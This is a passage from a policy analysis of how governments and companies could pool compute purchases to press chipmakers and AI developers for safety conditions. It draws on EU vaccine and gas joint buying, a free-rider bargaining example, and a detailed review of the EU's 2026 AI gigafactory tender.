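Researchers could use the reserve chips in normal times and give them up in an emergency, much as the IEA counts oil that refineries use every day towards a country's reserves. The government could also pay a data centre operator for the right to claim part of its capacity within a few days. To back up AI services, it would need a model it could run without the developer's help, such as an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). Its own staff would have to test the model regularly, because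 an untested backup is likely to fail when needed.

A reserve would improve a buyer's outside option, which is the value it could get without a deal. In the bargaining model, each extra unit of that value raises the buyer's gain from the deal by 1 − β, or half a unit if β is one half. The reserve would also make a threat to leave more believable. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. A government with a working backup could threaten to drop a developer that refused a safety test, because essential services would keep running while it found a replacement.

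But the reserve does not change the seller's outside option. In the earlier worked example, a seller with a queue would accept at most 10 in conditions, however large the group's reserve is. A reserve would therefore help most against sellers with spare capacity and AI developers that compete closely. It would add little bargaining power against Nvidia while Nvidia's queue lasts.

Building the reserve would also mean buying chips, probably from Nvidia. Kilian and Zhou estimate that the expansion of the American oil reserve between 2001 and 2005 raised the oil price by only about $4 a barrel, so governments can build stocks gradually without much harm. If governments rushed to buy chips in 2026, they would have to queue with every other buyer. If demand fell, they could buy the reserve more cheaply and ask Nvidia to accept safety conditions in the order.

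## Joint buying of gas and vaccines, and proposals for a compute buyers' group

Members of the International Energy Agency share oil in a crisis but buy it separately. The European Union has twice coordinated purchasing. In 2020 and 2021 its executive, the European Commission, signed contracts for Covid-19 vaccines on behalf of all 27 member states, and these delivered nearly a billion doses by the end of 2021. In 2023 the Commission opened AggregateEU, an online platform where companies could pool their demand for natural gas, but it led to few confirmed purchases.

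### How the EU bought vaccines

Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands formed their own group to buy COVID-19 vaccines in May 2020. On June 13 AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses, and within a week the European Commission had taken over the talks for all 27 EU countries. The Commission warned that countries rushing to secure their own supplies would raise the price for everyone and leave some without vaccines, according to Science|Business' *EU’s COVID-19 vaccines plan aims to avoid ‘harmful competition’ between member states* (2020).

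The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020) sets out the terms between the Commission and the member states, which gave the Commission a mandate to sign advance purchase agreements. Under such a contract, the EU paid a manufacturer before anyone knew whether its vaccine would work, in return for a set number of doses at a set price. Talks with a manufacturer could begin only if at least four states supported them. If a contract obliged states to buy, each had five working days to opt out, and silence counted as consent. States would receive doses in proportion to their populations.

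The members also promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. A state that opted out of a contract could hold its own talks only after the Commission had signed. The Commission reminded governments of this promise after hearing that some might be planning separate deals.

By November 2021 the Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). The contracts covered up to 4.6 billion doses and were worth about €71 billion.

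| Buyer | Start of joint or national programme | Doses secured | Average price per dose | Priority over other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | June 18, 2020 | Up to 4.6 billion | About €15 | In none of the eight advance purchase agreements |
| Britain | April 17, 2020 | 417 million | About £10 (roughly €12) | In four of its first five contracts |
| United States | May 15, 2020 | 1.7 billion | About $17 (roughly €14) | Yes, through the Defense Production Act |

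The EU secured the most doses and paid the highest average price. The averages cover different mixes of vaccines, so they can't show what member states would have paid separately. A small country such as Malta may well have done better in the group than alone. But the figures give no sign that the EU got a discount for buying in bulk, which is consistent with the evidence from antibiotics.

### What the EU could and could not enforce

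In the first quarter of 2021 AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses to the EU instead of the 120 million in its contract. The contract included no specific remedy for this, so the Commission sued under Belgian law. In June a Brussels court found that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached the contract by not using two of its factories for EU orders, which gave priority to Britain. The court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by September 27 or pay €10 for each missing dose, up to €500 million. The two sides settled in September on a firmer schedule that ran to March 2022, and the Commission dropped its claims for compensation.

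The Commission won in court, but Britain had already received its doses. A compute buyers' group could have the same trouble if a chipmaker fell behind and was contractually bound to fill a hyperscaler's orders first.

The European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU had obtained the vaccines it needed but had limited leverage when supplies fell short. Four of the 11 contracts stated that the manufacturer was not liable for late delivery. The negotiating team didn't examine the companies' supply chains until most contracts were signed, whereas Britain and the United States had supply-chain experts from the start. Four later contracts reduced the price of late doses, and two from 2021 included penalties to protect the EU's priority from 2022 onward.

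The liability term in the vaccine contracts resembles a safety condition. EU law makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The United States had given vaccine makers immunity from such claims, and the Commission told the auditors that the industry pressed for the same in Europe. The negotiators refused, and every contract respects the EU law. In return, member states agreed to pay the compensation and legal costs if a patient won a claim, except in cases such as gross negligence. The buyers kept the liability rule but took on most of its cost, as the bargaining model predicts when a seller has plenty of other customers.

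The United States obtained a condition closer to an audit. Five of its six vaccine agreements placed government officials inside the manufacturers' facilities, where they could see production problems. A government that paid for a data centre could ask for similar access.

The auditors also found that the EU had broken its own procedure for the largest contract. In March 2021 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen held the preliminary talks with Pfizer and BioNTech herself, without the joint negotiating team. The contract covered 900 million doses, with an option for 900 million more. When the auditors asked for records of the talks, the Commission provided none. If a leader negotiated a compute contract this way, other members of the buyers' group could not tell whether she had traded a safety condition for a better price.

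### Why gas contracts stayed outside the scheme

The EU launched AggregateEU, a platform for buying gas jointly, in April 2023, after Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe. Companies entered the amount of gas they wanted, the platform added up their requests, and suppliers made offers. The platform then matched buyers with suppliers, starting with the cheapest offers. The matched companies negotiated privately and were not bound by the prices on the platform.

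In five short-term rounds, companies requested more than 55 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas and the platform matched more than 43 bcm, according to the European Commission's *AggregateEU*. In two rounds for longer contracts, companies requested 34 bcm in February 2024 and 29 bcm in March 2025. In April 2026 von der Leyen put the total matched at 77 bcm, a figure that appears on the European Commission's *EU Energy and Raw Materials Platform*.

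A match only introduces a buyer to a seller, though. The Financial Times' *EU joint gas-buying effort fails to ignite market* cited people who had seen internal data as saying that companies had told the Commission of contracts for only about 1 bcm by 2024, when the platform had matched 43 bcm. Companies didn't have to report their contracts, so the true figure could be higher, and the European Court of Auditors (2024) could not tell whether the platform had lowered anyone's prices. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *EU Joint Purchasing of Gas* (2023) had said the real test was whether buyers signed contracts and got lower prices.

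The law committed buyers to very little. Member states had to make their companies submit requests equal to 15% of the national target for gas storage, but a company could submit a request and then buy nothing. Buyers also had good alternatives. By the time the platform opened, the large price differences between European gas markets had mostly disappeared. The Norwegian producer Equinor told the Financial Times that it was hard to see a role for the platform in a market that worked well. Andreas Guth of the industry association Eurogas said that companies could not form buying consortiums without an exemption from competition law. The platform probably helped small companies most, since they made up two thirds of those seeking gas.

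AggregateEU did set one condition for sellers, admitting only non-Russian suppliers, according to Frontier Economics' *Frontier supports European Commission review of common gas purchasing*. Companies could still buy Russian gas elsewhere. The EU is now using legislation instead, and Enerdata's *European Commission restarts joint gas procurement scheme* reports a ban on Russian liquefied gas from January 2027. A voluntary platform for chips would have the same weakness, because governments could list their needs on it, meet suppliers who accept safety terms, and then sign with someone else.

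Joint gas buying remains voluntary. In October 2026, von der Leyen again called for European countries to buy gas together to avoid bidding against one another (Ulvin 2026, *Von der Leyen*).

### Why each member is tempted to leave

A vaccine dose mostly protects the country that buys it, so each member of the EU scheme had its own reason to pay. A firm-wide safety audit of an AI company protects every country, including those that paid nothing, which economists call free riders.

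The earlier worked example shows how strong the temptation is. Five countries each buy 2 units of compute from a seller with a queue and share the cost of a firm-wide audit that each values at 20. The audit costs 50, and each order covers 2 of that at the ordinary price, so if n countries join, each has to pay an extra

50 ÷ n − 2

With five members, that is 8 each. Suppose also that a country buying alone gets its chips sooner because it doesn't wait for the group to negotiate, and that this is worth 4. The table shows what one country gains, depending on how many of the other four join.

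| Others that join | If this country joins | If it buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Three | 20 − 10.5 = 9.5 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Two | 20 − 14.7 = 5.3 | 4 (no audit) |
| One or none | 0 (no audit) | 4 (no audit) |

Each country gains 12 if all five join and 4 if all five buy alone. But a country that leaves the full group doubles its gain to 24, because the other four will still pay for the audit. The exception, in the third row, is when only two others have joined. A country then does better by joining, because without it the other two would have to pay 23 each, more than the audit is worth to them. The likely result is that three countries pay for the audit and two benefit without paying.

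The problem doesn't arise for contract-specific conditions. A country that wants monitoring of its own machines has to pay for it, and nobody else benefits much.

### Four ways to hold a group together

An exclusive mandate, like the EU's for vaccines, stops members from buying ahead of the group. In the example, this removes the gain of 4 from faster delivery, but a country would still gain 20 outside the group, compared with 12 inside. A mandate is therefore not enough for a firm-wide condition. A mandate also binds only governments, and many "sovereign" chip orders come from telephone companies and local cloud providers.

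Pooling money works better because a country that has paid its 8 into a common fund before talks begin saves nothing on the audit by buying alone. It gains only the 4 for speed, and an exclusive mandate would remove that gain too. The EU's €2.9 billion vaccine fund came mostly from the EU budget, and manufacturers received more than €2.55 billion of it as down payments. These down payments were under 4% of the value of the contracts, since member states paid for their own doses. A compute group could likewise pool only the cost of the condition, which is 40 out of a total bill of 340 in the example, and let members pay for their own chips. The main difficulty is getting countries to contribute.

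The seller could also promise to serve members first. In the example, a country would do better in the full group than buying alone only if this promise were worth more than 12 to it. It might be worth that much during a shortage, because a delayed data centre costs its owner a lot. But a chipmaker with a queue of orders would charge for the promise, and the EU failed to get one in any of its early vaccine contracts.

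Finally, the group could agree that its terms take effect only if enough countries sign. If all five have to sign, a country that refuses gets 4 instead of 24, so joining, which gives it 12, becomes its best choice. This rule costs nothing and also lets the seller know how large the order will be. But requiring all five to sign gives each country a veto, which it could use to demand a data centre or a lower contribution. Setting the minimum at four would reduce that risk but let one country free-ride. The EU's rule that four states had to support each negotiation was not a minimum of this kind, since other states could still opt out.

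All of these remedies need enforcement. The vaccine agreement was binding under EU law, but a group that included Japan or Canada would have no common court. It would probably have to enforce its rules by withholding something members value, such as shared computing time or the full results of safety tests.

### What governments have been urged to do

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes a "contribution-for-access" rule, under which only countries that keep contributing could use the group's shared models and subsidised compute. Governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories, such as telecoms and robotics, for a set period, and would open their tenders to one another's companies. The paper compares these commitments to the launch orders that made Airbus aircraft possible to finance. It notes that EU public bodies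 buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, although much of that goes on roads, hospitals and the like.

The conditions in the Brookings proposal concern security, legal jurisdiction and the ability to switch suppliers. They would protect a hospital or power grid from foreign control, but would not require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Most of the money would also go to the members' own companies, so the group would have little influence over OpenAI or Google. The plan to jointly buy and stockpile advanced AI chips could be more useful for safety, but Brookings doesn't suggest asking the chipmaker for anything in return.

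Other researchers want the middle powers to build frontier models instead of buying them. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect the largest training runs to cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and argue that only a partnership of countries could afford to stay at the frontier. The partnership might rent compute at first but should own it later. They treat responsible development as both a goal and a way to attract researchers. The members would set the safety rules themselves, so they would need no purchase conditions, but their rules would not bind other developers. Abecassis and colleagues hope that competition for talent would spread the rules, which seems optimistic while American companies can pay far more. A safety-minded partnership could also add another competitor to the race.

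The proposal closest to a safety-conscious buyer group covers only Britain and Canada. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends that the two countries share public procurement, technical standards and the checking of AI products. Britain's AI Security Institute would work with its Canadian counterparts to test whether companies meet the common standards. The tests would cover both security threats and "long-term existential risk". But the proposal doesn't specify what would happen to a company that failed, and its main argument for joint buying is lower costs and greater bargaining power.

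Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists joint buying as one of four options. A country could also specialise in one part of the supply chain, mix suppliers from several countries, or align itself with the United States or China. The paper's example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in the Stargate data centre programme and gained access to advanced American models. Alignment is faster than building a group and suits a country with money and energy to offer, but the country may have to accept its partner's standards. A government that aligned with the United States could hardly insist on stricter safety terms than Washington wanted.

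Chatham House recommends that countries pooling their resources buy compute jointly and harmonise procurement standards, to gain bargaining power and protect themselves from coercion. Its recommendations do not include safety terms, but these would be easy to add, because a buyers' group would also need a common tender standard to set a safety condition. At present, only the RUSI proposal gives safety testing a central role.

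### Which countries a group would need

Individual orders are too small to matter to Nvidia. Japan's Noetra project, a partnership of 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. At $50,000 each, they would account for about a third of 1% of Nvidia's expected revenue this year. Canada's £1.1 billion programme for domestic compute would account for about the same share, even if Canada spent it all on Nvidia chips in one year. Only a group that included the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and the Gulf states would come near the earlier estimate of 6–13%, and these countries want different things.

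| Possible member | What it would bring | What it mainly wants |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The largest public budget and existing AI rules | Independence, with data centres in its own member states |
| Japan | Robotics, industrial data, chip materials | Reliable access to American chips and room to switch suppliers |
| South Korea | Memory chips and competitive AI models | Export markets for both |
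| Britain and Canada | Safety testing and research | Wider use of AI, including in defence |
| United Arab Emirates | Capital and energy | Access to the most advanced American technology |

South Korea's position is the most awkward. Its companies make much of the memory that Nvidia needs, so it would add more bargaining power to a buyers' group than its orders alone would. But a condition that reduced Nvidia's sales would also hurt the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Brookings argues that countries should not use such positions to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation with the United States.

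Even joining a buyers' group could cause trouble with the United States. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling signatories that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a buyers' group.

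A smaller group could be enough for AI services, where governments can choose among several developers. The EU, Britain and Canada would be a natural start, because the EU has the budget and a code of practice that most large developers have signed, and Britain has experienced testers. Japan would add another large public customer. The members would not need identical laws. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes arrangements in which countries use different rules to reach equivalent results on security and accountability. In a buyers' group, Canada or Japan could accept a British test of a model in its own tenders. A developer could then sell to all the members after passing one test, which would give it a reason to accept the terms even if no single order was large.

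## The European Union's joint purchase of compute time

The European Union and 18 of its member states are already buying compute together. Their tender of July 30, 2026, is for a share of the computing time at up to seven privately run "AI gigafactories". Most of the tender's many conditions protect European control over the sites, and its specifications do not require anyone to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

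### One agent for eighteen governments

The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which added AI gigafactories to EuroHPC JU's work in January. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation allows the EU and its partner states either to pay part of the equipment cost directly or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. In guidance from before the tender, EuroHPC JU expected to let each consortium choose. The final tender offers only the promise to buy, so a consortium has to raise the money and build the site before the public buyers pay anything.

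Each state first had to sign a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC JU and commit money. The 18 signatories include France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain but not the Netherlands, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*. EuroHPC JU runs the tender, signs the contracts and manages them for all the members. A state must pay only for a site on its own territory. If no consortium wins there, the state owes nothing but may still buy time at the other sites on the common terms. The states have no role in choosing the winners.

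This arrangement makes it hard for a member to trade away a condition for earlier delivery, because the member doesn't manage the contract. It also gives governments a selfish reason to take part, since their money helps to build a data centre at home. But it pools less bargaining power than one might expect from eighteen members, because at most sites a consortium's main public customers will be the EU and the host state.

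EuroHPC JU will sign a six-and-a-half-year framework contract with each winning consortium, which gets up to 18 months to set up the site and then provides five years of service. Separate "specific contracts" set the services and budget for each stage. Payments start only after the site has passed a technical audit and begun operating. Public buyers will get managed platforms for developing models and ready-made AI services, such as hosted models that a town hall could use without its own AI staff, rather than bare chips.

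The buyers also had more legal freedom than an ordinary ministry would. The tender comes under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending by EU bodies, rather than the 2014 directive. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the WTO's procurement agreement does not apply, and a security provision of the Financial Regulation lets the buyers restrict who takes part.

### How much money and how many chips

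The tender has separate categories for medium and large sites. Consortia build in two phases, and only the first has firm funding.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of winners | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size, phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Further EU money per site, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
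| Minimum size after phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Equipment spending needed to receive all the EU money | €2.9 billion | €5.9 billion |

The EU has firmly committed €1 billion (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million). Up to €4 billion more depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament still have to settle. National governments must at least match the EU's money in both phases. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, stresses how little of the €30 billion headline figure is committed.

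The EU's payments to a site may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. The last row of the table is calculated from this limit (€500 million ÷ 0.17, for example). With matching national money, public payments could reach 34% of the equipment cost. That would probably buy less than a third of the machines' time, because the hourly price also has to cover the building, electricity, staff and profit.

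The minimum sizes require fewer chips than they seem to. EuroHPC JU calculates H100-equivalents with its own formula, which combines a chip's speed at several levels of numerical precision with its memory bandwidth. Google's TPUv7 counts as 3.34, compared with about 2.3 in Epoch AI's figures. One of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips counts as 7.27, so a large site could meet its final minimum with about 13,800 of them. The seven minimums total 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 82,500 Rubin chips. The earlier estimate of $35 billion for the seven sites assumed 700,000 actual chips and would be far too high if consortia built only the minimum. They have some reason to build more, since larger sites score more points and they would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment to receive the full EU contribution.

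Even a large site of the minimum size, 100,000 H100-equivalents, would matter for safety, because at 40% utilisation it would perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The two phases also divide the price risk differently. Bidders offer a fixed price for phase 1, so governments will overpay if rental prices fall. For phase 2, 20% of the price is fixed and 80% follows two indexes, one of producer prices for electronics and energy and the other of market rents for three leading chips. If rents fell by a quarter and producer prices didn't change, the phase 2 price would fall by 20%. Indexing protects taxpayers but makes the purchase promise less useful to a consortium trying to borrow.

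### The conditions

The table sorts the main conditions by type and shows how the buyers would check them.

| Type | Condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The company that leads the consortium is under EU control | Ownership declaration, which an EU validation service reviews |
| Safety | Core operations and operational data stay in the EU | Evaluators score the bidder's plan |
| Safety | The operator screens all end users | Evaluators score the plan, and a public body monitors the screening |
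| Safety | A public body approves access agreements with non-EU entities that raise security concerns | The body's own decision |
| Safety | The project complies with the AI Act | Ordinary enforcement of the law |
| Reporting | The consortium reports changes in its ownership at once | Review by the EU validation service |
| Access | Public users get a guaranteed share of computing time | Contract terms on service levels |
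| Access | The operator gradually opens the site to more European users | Evaluators score the plan |

The most developed check is on ownership. Each consortium must appoint a coordinator controlled by EU citizens or companies. Besides majority ownership, EuroHPC JU counts factors such as veto rights, board seats, and commercial or financial ties as control. American companies may join a consortium but can't lead it. If the coordinator later comes under foreign control, the buyers may end the contract.

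User screening could do more for the public. The operator must screen every request for access. Before it serves a non-EU customer that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy, it must also get approval from the site's Public Governance Body, which is made up of the European Commission and the states that fund the site. But the screening is meant to keep out hostile foreigners, so a European start-up that wanted to train a model with dangerous abilities would not need the body's approval. The body also monitors what types of users the site has and how the operator screens them, but if it finds the screening inadequate, it can only suggest improvements. It can approve or refuse only sensitive access agreements and major changes in the site's ownership, finances or purpose.

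The duty to comply with the AI Act adds little, because the law already applies. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, AI from the gigafactories will follow European standards on safety and ethics. The specifications support this mainly by repeating existing legal duties and rewarding bidders who offer tools for meeting them.

### What the evaluators reward

EuroHPC JU first scores each bid's technical quality, impact and finances, and that result makes up half of the final score. The size of the site and the quality of its services make up a quarter, and the price makes up the other quarter.

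| What evaluators score | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Price of the computing time | 25% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of chips, in H100-equivalents | 12.5% |
| Impact on Europe's AI industry and technological independence | 10% |
| Platforms for developing models | 6.25% |
| Ready-made AI services, including safety tools | 6.25% |
| Service quality, security and user screening | 3% |
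| Security of the supply chain | 1.6% |
| Other technical quality, such as the site, power and experience | 15.4% |

User screening is one of several items that together make up 3% of the final score, while the number of chips makes up 12%. EuroHPC JU rejects any bid that earns fewer than 9 of the 15 points for service quality and security, but a bidder with good customer support and encryption could pass with a mediocre screening plan.

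The score for ready-made services covers "AI guardrails" (software that blocks harmful or forbidden outputs), compliance tools, and auditing mechanisms in line with the AI Act. These are useful for a town hall with a chatbot, but they are products the operator offers its users and would not restrain a developer that trains its own model at the site.

The requirements and award criteria include detailed tests of how fast the machines run, but no evaluations of models for dangerous abilities. They also don't require the operator to report incidents to the buyers. The specifications' references to the model framework contract mention service levels, price updates, conflicts of interest and approval for sensitive access, but not safety testing. General law still requires some reporting. The EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, which bidders must follow, requires operators to notify national authorities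 of serious cyber incidents, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

This looks like a missed opportunity, because the buyers will be paying for hosted models and could have required the operator to hand over a safety test report for each model it offers to public users. The condition would concern the service they are buying, so it would probably satisfy EU procurement law's limits on conditions. It would also cost little, since most large developers already prepare similar reports under the EU's code of practice. EuroHPC JU might still add it to a later specific contract, but the operator could then ask for more money.

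### The exemption for hyperscalers

A consortium can rent part of its site to hyperscalers and other large "anchor customers". These customers may run their share of the machines themselves and sell services to their own users. Under the specifications, the conditions on European control and on keeping data in the EU might not apply to these customers.

If an American cloud company leased half of a site and rented it out to a drug company and a model developer, the cloud company could manage those machines with its own staff and software, and the drug company's data could come under American law. Someone would still have to screen both the drug company and the developer, because the duty to screen end users applies to the whole site "without exception", and the specifications give capacity managed by hyperscalers as an example of what the duty covers.

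Screening the cloud company's customers is the weak point. The site's operator has no contract with them and may not know who they are, so it would need a flow-down clause requiring the cloud company to screen them and share the results. Large cloud companies may resist showing their customer files to a consortium that includes a competitor. The specifications leave the screening method to the bidders.

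Of the two protections, the buyers kept screening, which is the more useful one for AI safety. Screening might stop a dangerous model from being trained on these machines, but if one were trained there, it would make little difference to the public whether the machines were under European or American management. The buyers are also asking for a condition that covers every tenant, although they are paying for at most about a third of the equipment. If consortia accept and enforce it, that will be good evidence that a minority customer can set rules for a whole site.

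### The Commission's reasoning and Open Future's criticism

The European Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion, which it wants private investors to provide. EuroHPC JU expects the public purchases to attract more than €20 billion of private money by making the projects less risky. Hyperscalers would be early customers, helping a site cover its costs in its first years, but the operator would have to follow a schedule for bringing in more European users. The Commission also hopes that steady demand will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

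Open Future, a think tank that works on digital policy, supports using public purchasing to steer investment but doubts that this tender can do it. It cites the Commission's own forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. A consortium looking for large, reliable tenants will probably end up with the same companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Much of the capital may be American too, as it already is in the rest of the European market. Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers need such large sites, and points out that building them first pushes AI development in that direction.

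The argument about tenants is strong, and the Commission has not fully answered it. A bidder's plan for widening the customer base affects its score, but a tenant that provides most of a site's income will be hard to replace in year four. The argument about size is weaker in late 2026 because compute is scarce and rents are rising, but it will look stronger if demand falls before the sites open.

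Reliance on hyperscalers also creates a safety problem, because the more a site depends on them, the harder it is for its operator to enforce strict screening of the hyperscalers' customers.

### Why the deadline keeps moving

EuroHPC JU planned to launch the tender in February 2026 or later and did so at the end of July. Since then it has postponed the deadline for bids several times.

| Announced or reported | Change | Reason |
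|---|---|---|
| October 22 | From November 12 to December 3 | A newspaper headline says no bids had arrived |
| November 5 | Medium sites only: to February 4, 2027 | To let states finish budget procedures and commit money |
| November 30 | Large sites only: from December 3 to December 30 | To give bidders more time to prepare |

The claim about missing bids comes from Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no* (2026). Outsiders can't confirm it because bidders submit through an electronic system, EuroHPC JU treats all bids as confidential, and EU buyers may not examine their contents until the deadline has passed. Even if no bids had arrived three weeks before the deadline, that would not mean much, since a bid can run to 300 pages and a bidder gains nothing by sending it early.

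The November 5 notice doesn't settle the question either. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU told bidders that "draft and submitted tenders" in the system would not count and that they would have to resubmit them. This may just be standard wording for a change of submission links.

Some companies have said publicly that they want to bid. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that a Spanish group is preparing an offer for a large site. The group includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and the construction company ACS. In Czechia, the telecoms company České Radiokomunikace plans to apply, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026). An informal call in 2025 drew 77 non-binding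 proposals.

The official reasons are believable and matter more for a buyer group than the headline. The regulation required states to commit their money before the tender opened, and EuroHPC JU's earlier guidance allowed provisional commitments from states that had not yet passed their budgets. Some governments evidently needed even more time. A hyperscaler can approve a multi-billion-dollar order in weeks, while 18 governments need their parliaments, finance ministries and procurement offices to complete their work in time. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. Because construction can take up to 18 months after the contracts are signed, most sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

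### Bargaining power over operators and chip sellers

The timing of payments gives the buyers influence over operators. A five-year purchase promise helps a consortium borrow, and the buyers can withhold payments if the service falls short. Phase 2 could bring a site four times as much EU money as phase 1, but it depends on the EU budget and on the consortium having met its contractual obligations. If those obligations included safety testing, the prospect of losing phase 2 money would be a strong way to enforce them. However, lenders will probably discount money that the EU has not yet approved, so the threat to withhold it may have less effect than the amounts suggest.

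The exemption for hyperscalers shows the limit of that influence. The buyers wanted European control over the sites but did not require it of the tenants who may pay for most of the capacity, probably because few consortia could find financing without them. The contracts have not been signed, so the tender so far shows only what governments are willing to ask for.

The public buyers have almost no influence over chip sellers. They pool their orders for computing time, but each consortium buys its own chips, so seven projects will compete with one another, and with everyone else, for Nvidia's and AMD's products. The EU has no purchase contract with either company to which it could attach conditions. The firm public money, including the minimum national share, is €2 billion over five years, or €400 million a year. That is roughly a thousandth of Nvidia's expected revenue this year, and only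 part of it will pay for chips.

The Commission's announcement, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, describes the letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as a follow-up to the trade deal between the EU and the United States, intended to give consortia "seamless access" to hardware. It does not mention how the companies should design or sell their chips. A letter of intent normally creates no duty to deliver, so a consortium can't rely on one in a shortage.

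The scoring further weakens the buyers' bargaining position. Bidders earn points for using the latest chips and for securing letters of intent with "key global technology providers", while European chips are optional. A consortium that got into a dispute with Nvidia over safety would therefore risk losing the tender.

The specifications could still be useful because they require bidders to show that their purchases of critical non-EU technology follow "pre-agreed security protocols". If the Commission and the member states used those protocols to require location checks on the gigafactories' chips, every consortium would have to ask its supplier for them. The requirement would cover only the chips at these sites, but it would give AMD or Qualcomm a reason to offer the feature before Nvidia does.

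## Buyer groups made up of companies

Companies buy far more compute than governments do, so a buyer group of companies could have much more bargaining power. Hyperscalers accounted for about 56% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. But safety conditions would bind the same companies that place the largest orders, and agreements among those companies attract the most scrutiny under competition law.

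### What each kind of company would gain

Hyperscalers have some reason to want safer hardware, because their machines hold other companies' models and a theft would drive customers away. If all of them asked Nvidia for tamper evidence together, paying for it would put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. Their interests diverge on most other terms, though. A condition that slowed Nvidia's deliveries would hurt Microsoft more than Google, which has its own chips. Requirements for customer screening and usage reports would apply to the hyperscalers themselves.

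Frontier developers would benefit from strict security at the sites where they rent compute. A common security standard would save each developer from negotiating its own. Developers would be much less keen on reporting large training runs, which could reveal their plans to rivals, or on tests that could delay a release.

Banks, insurers and other ordinary customers mainly buy AI services, and they want to know what could go wrong. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI. They describe the value of an AI project to a cautious company as

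risk-adjusted value = E − λ × σ

where E is the expected profit, σ measures how widely the profit could vary, and λ is the company's dislike of risk. Suppose a bank expects to earn 100 from an AI system, with σ at 60 and λ at 0.5. The project is worth 70 to it. If an outside audit of the developer reduced σ to 40, the project would be worth 80, so the bank would pay up to 10 for the audit.

Legal pressure adds to this demand. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the US Justice Department told companies in December to have rigorous internal controls on the AI they use. A bank can meet that expectation more easily if its supplier provides test results.

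However, the bank's calculation includes only its own losses. A model that helped a stranger build a weapon would not reduce the bank's profit unless a court or regulator made the bank pay. Customers would therefore push harder for reliability and data protection than for tests of the most dangerous abilities. Like the governments in the earlier example, each would also be tempted to let the others pay for a firm-wide audit.

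### Sellers that invest in their customers

A buyer group needs members willing to confront the seller, but many of the largest AI companies have financial ties to their suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, together as much as half of what Anthropic had promised to spend.

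If Anthropic joined a group that threatened to stop buying Nvidia chips, it would be threatening one of its own investors. A condition that slowed Anthropic's growth would reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its stake in Anthropic.

A buyer can also own part of its chip supplier. Under its October 2025 agreement with AMD, OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for a cent each as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. If OpenAI acquired them all, it would bear roughly a tenth of any profit AMD lost because of a safety condition.

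An investor could use its stake to demand safety conditions, and it would know more about the developer than an ordinary customer does. But Microsoft and Nvidia profit when Anthropic uses more compute, so they are unlikely to insist on a condition that reduces that use. Banks and insurers are more independent, although some large banks also lend to data centre builders.

### Joint purchasing in European competition law

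Companies that buy together are subject to competition law, which mostly doesn't apply to governments that do the same. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a public body doesn't act as a business when it buys goods for non-commercial use, in that case for Spain's health service.

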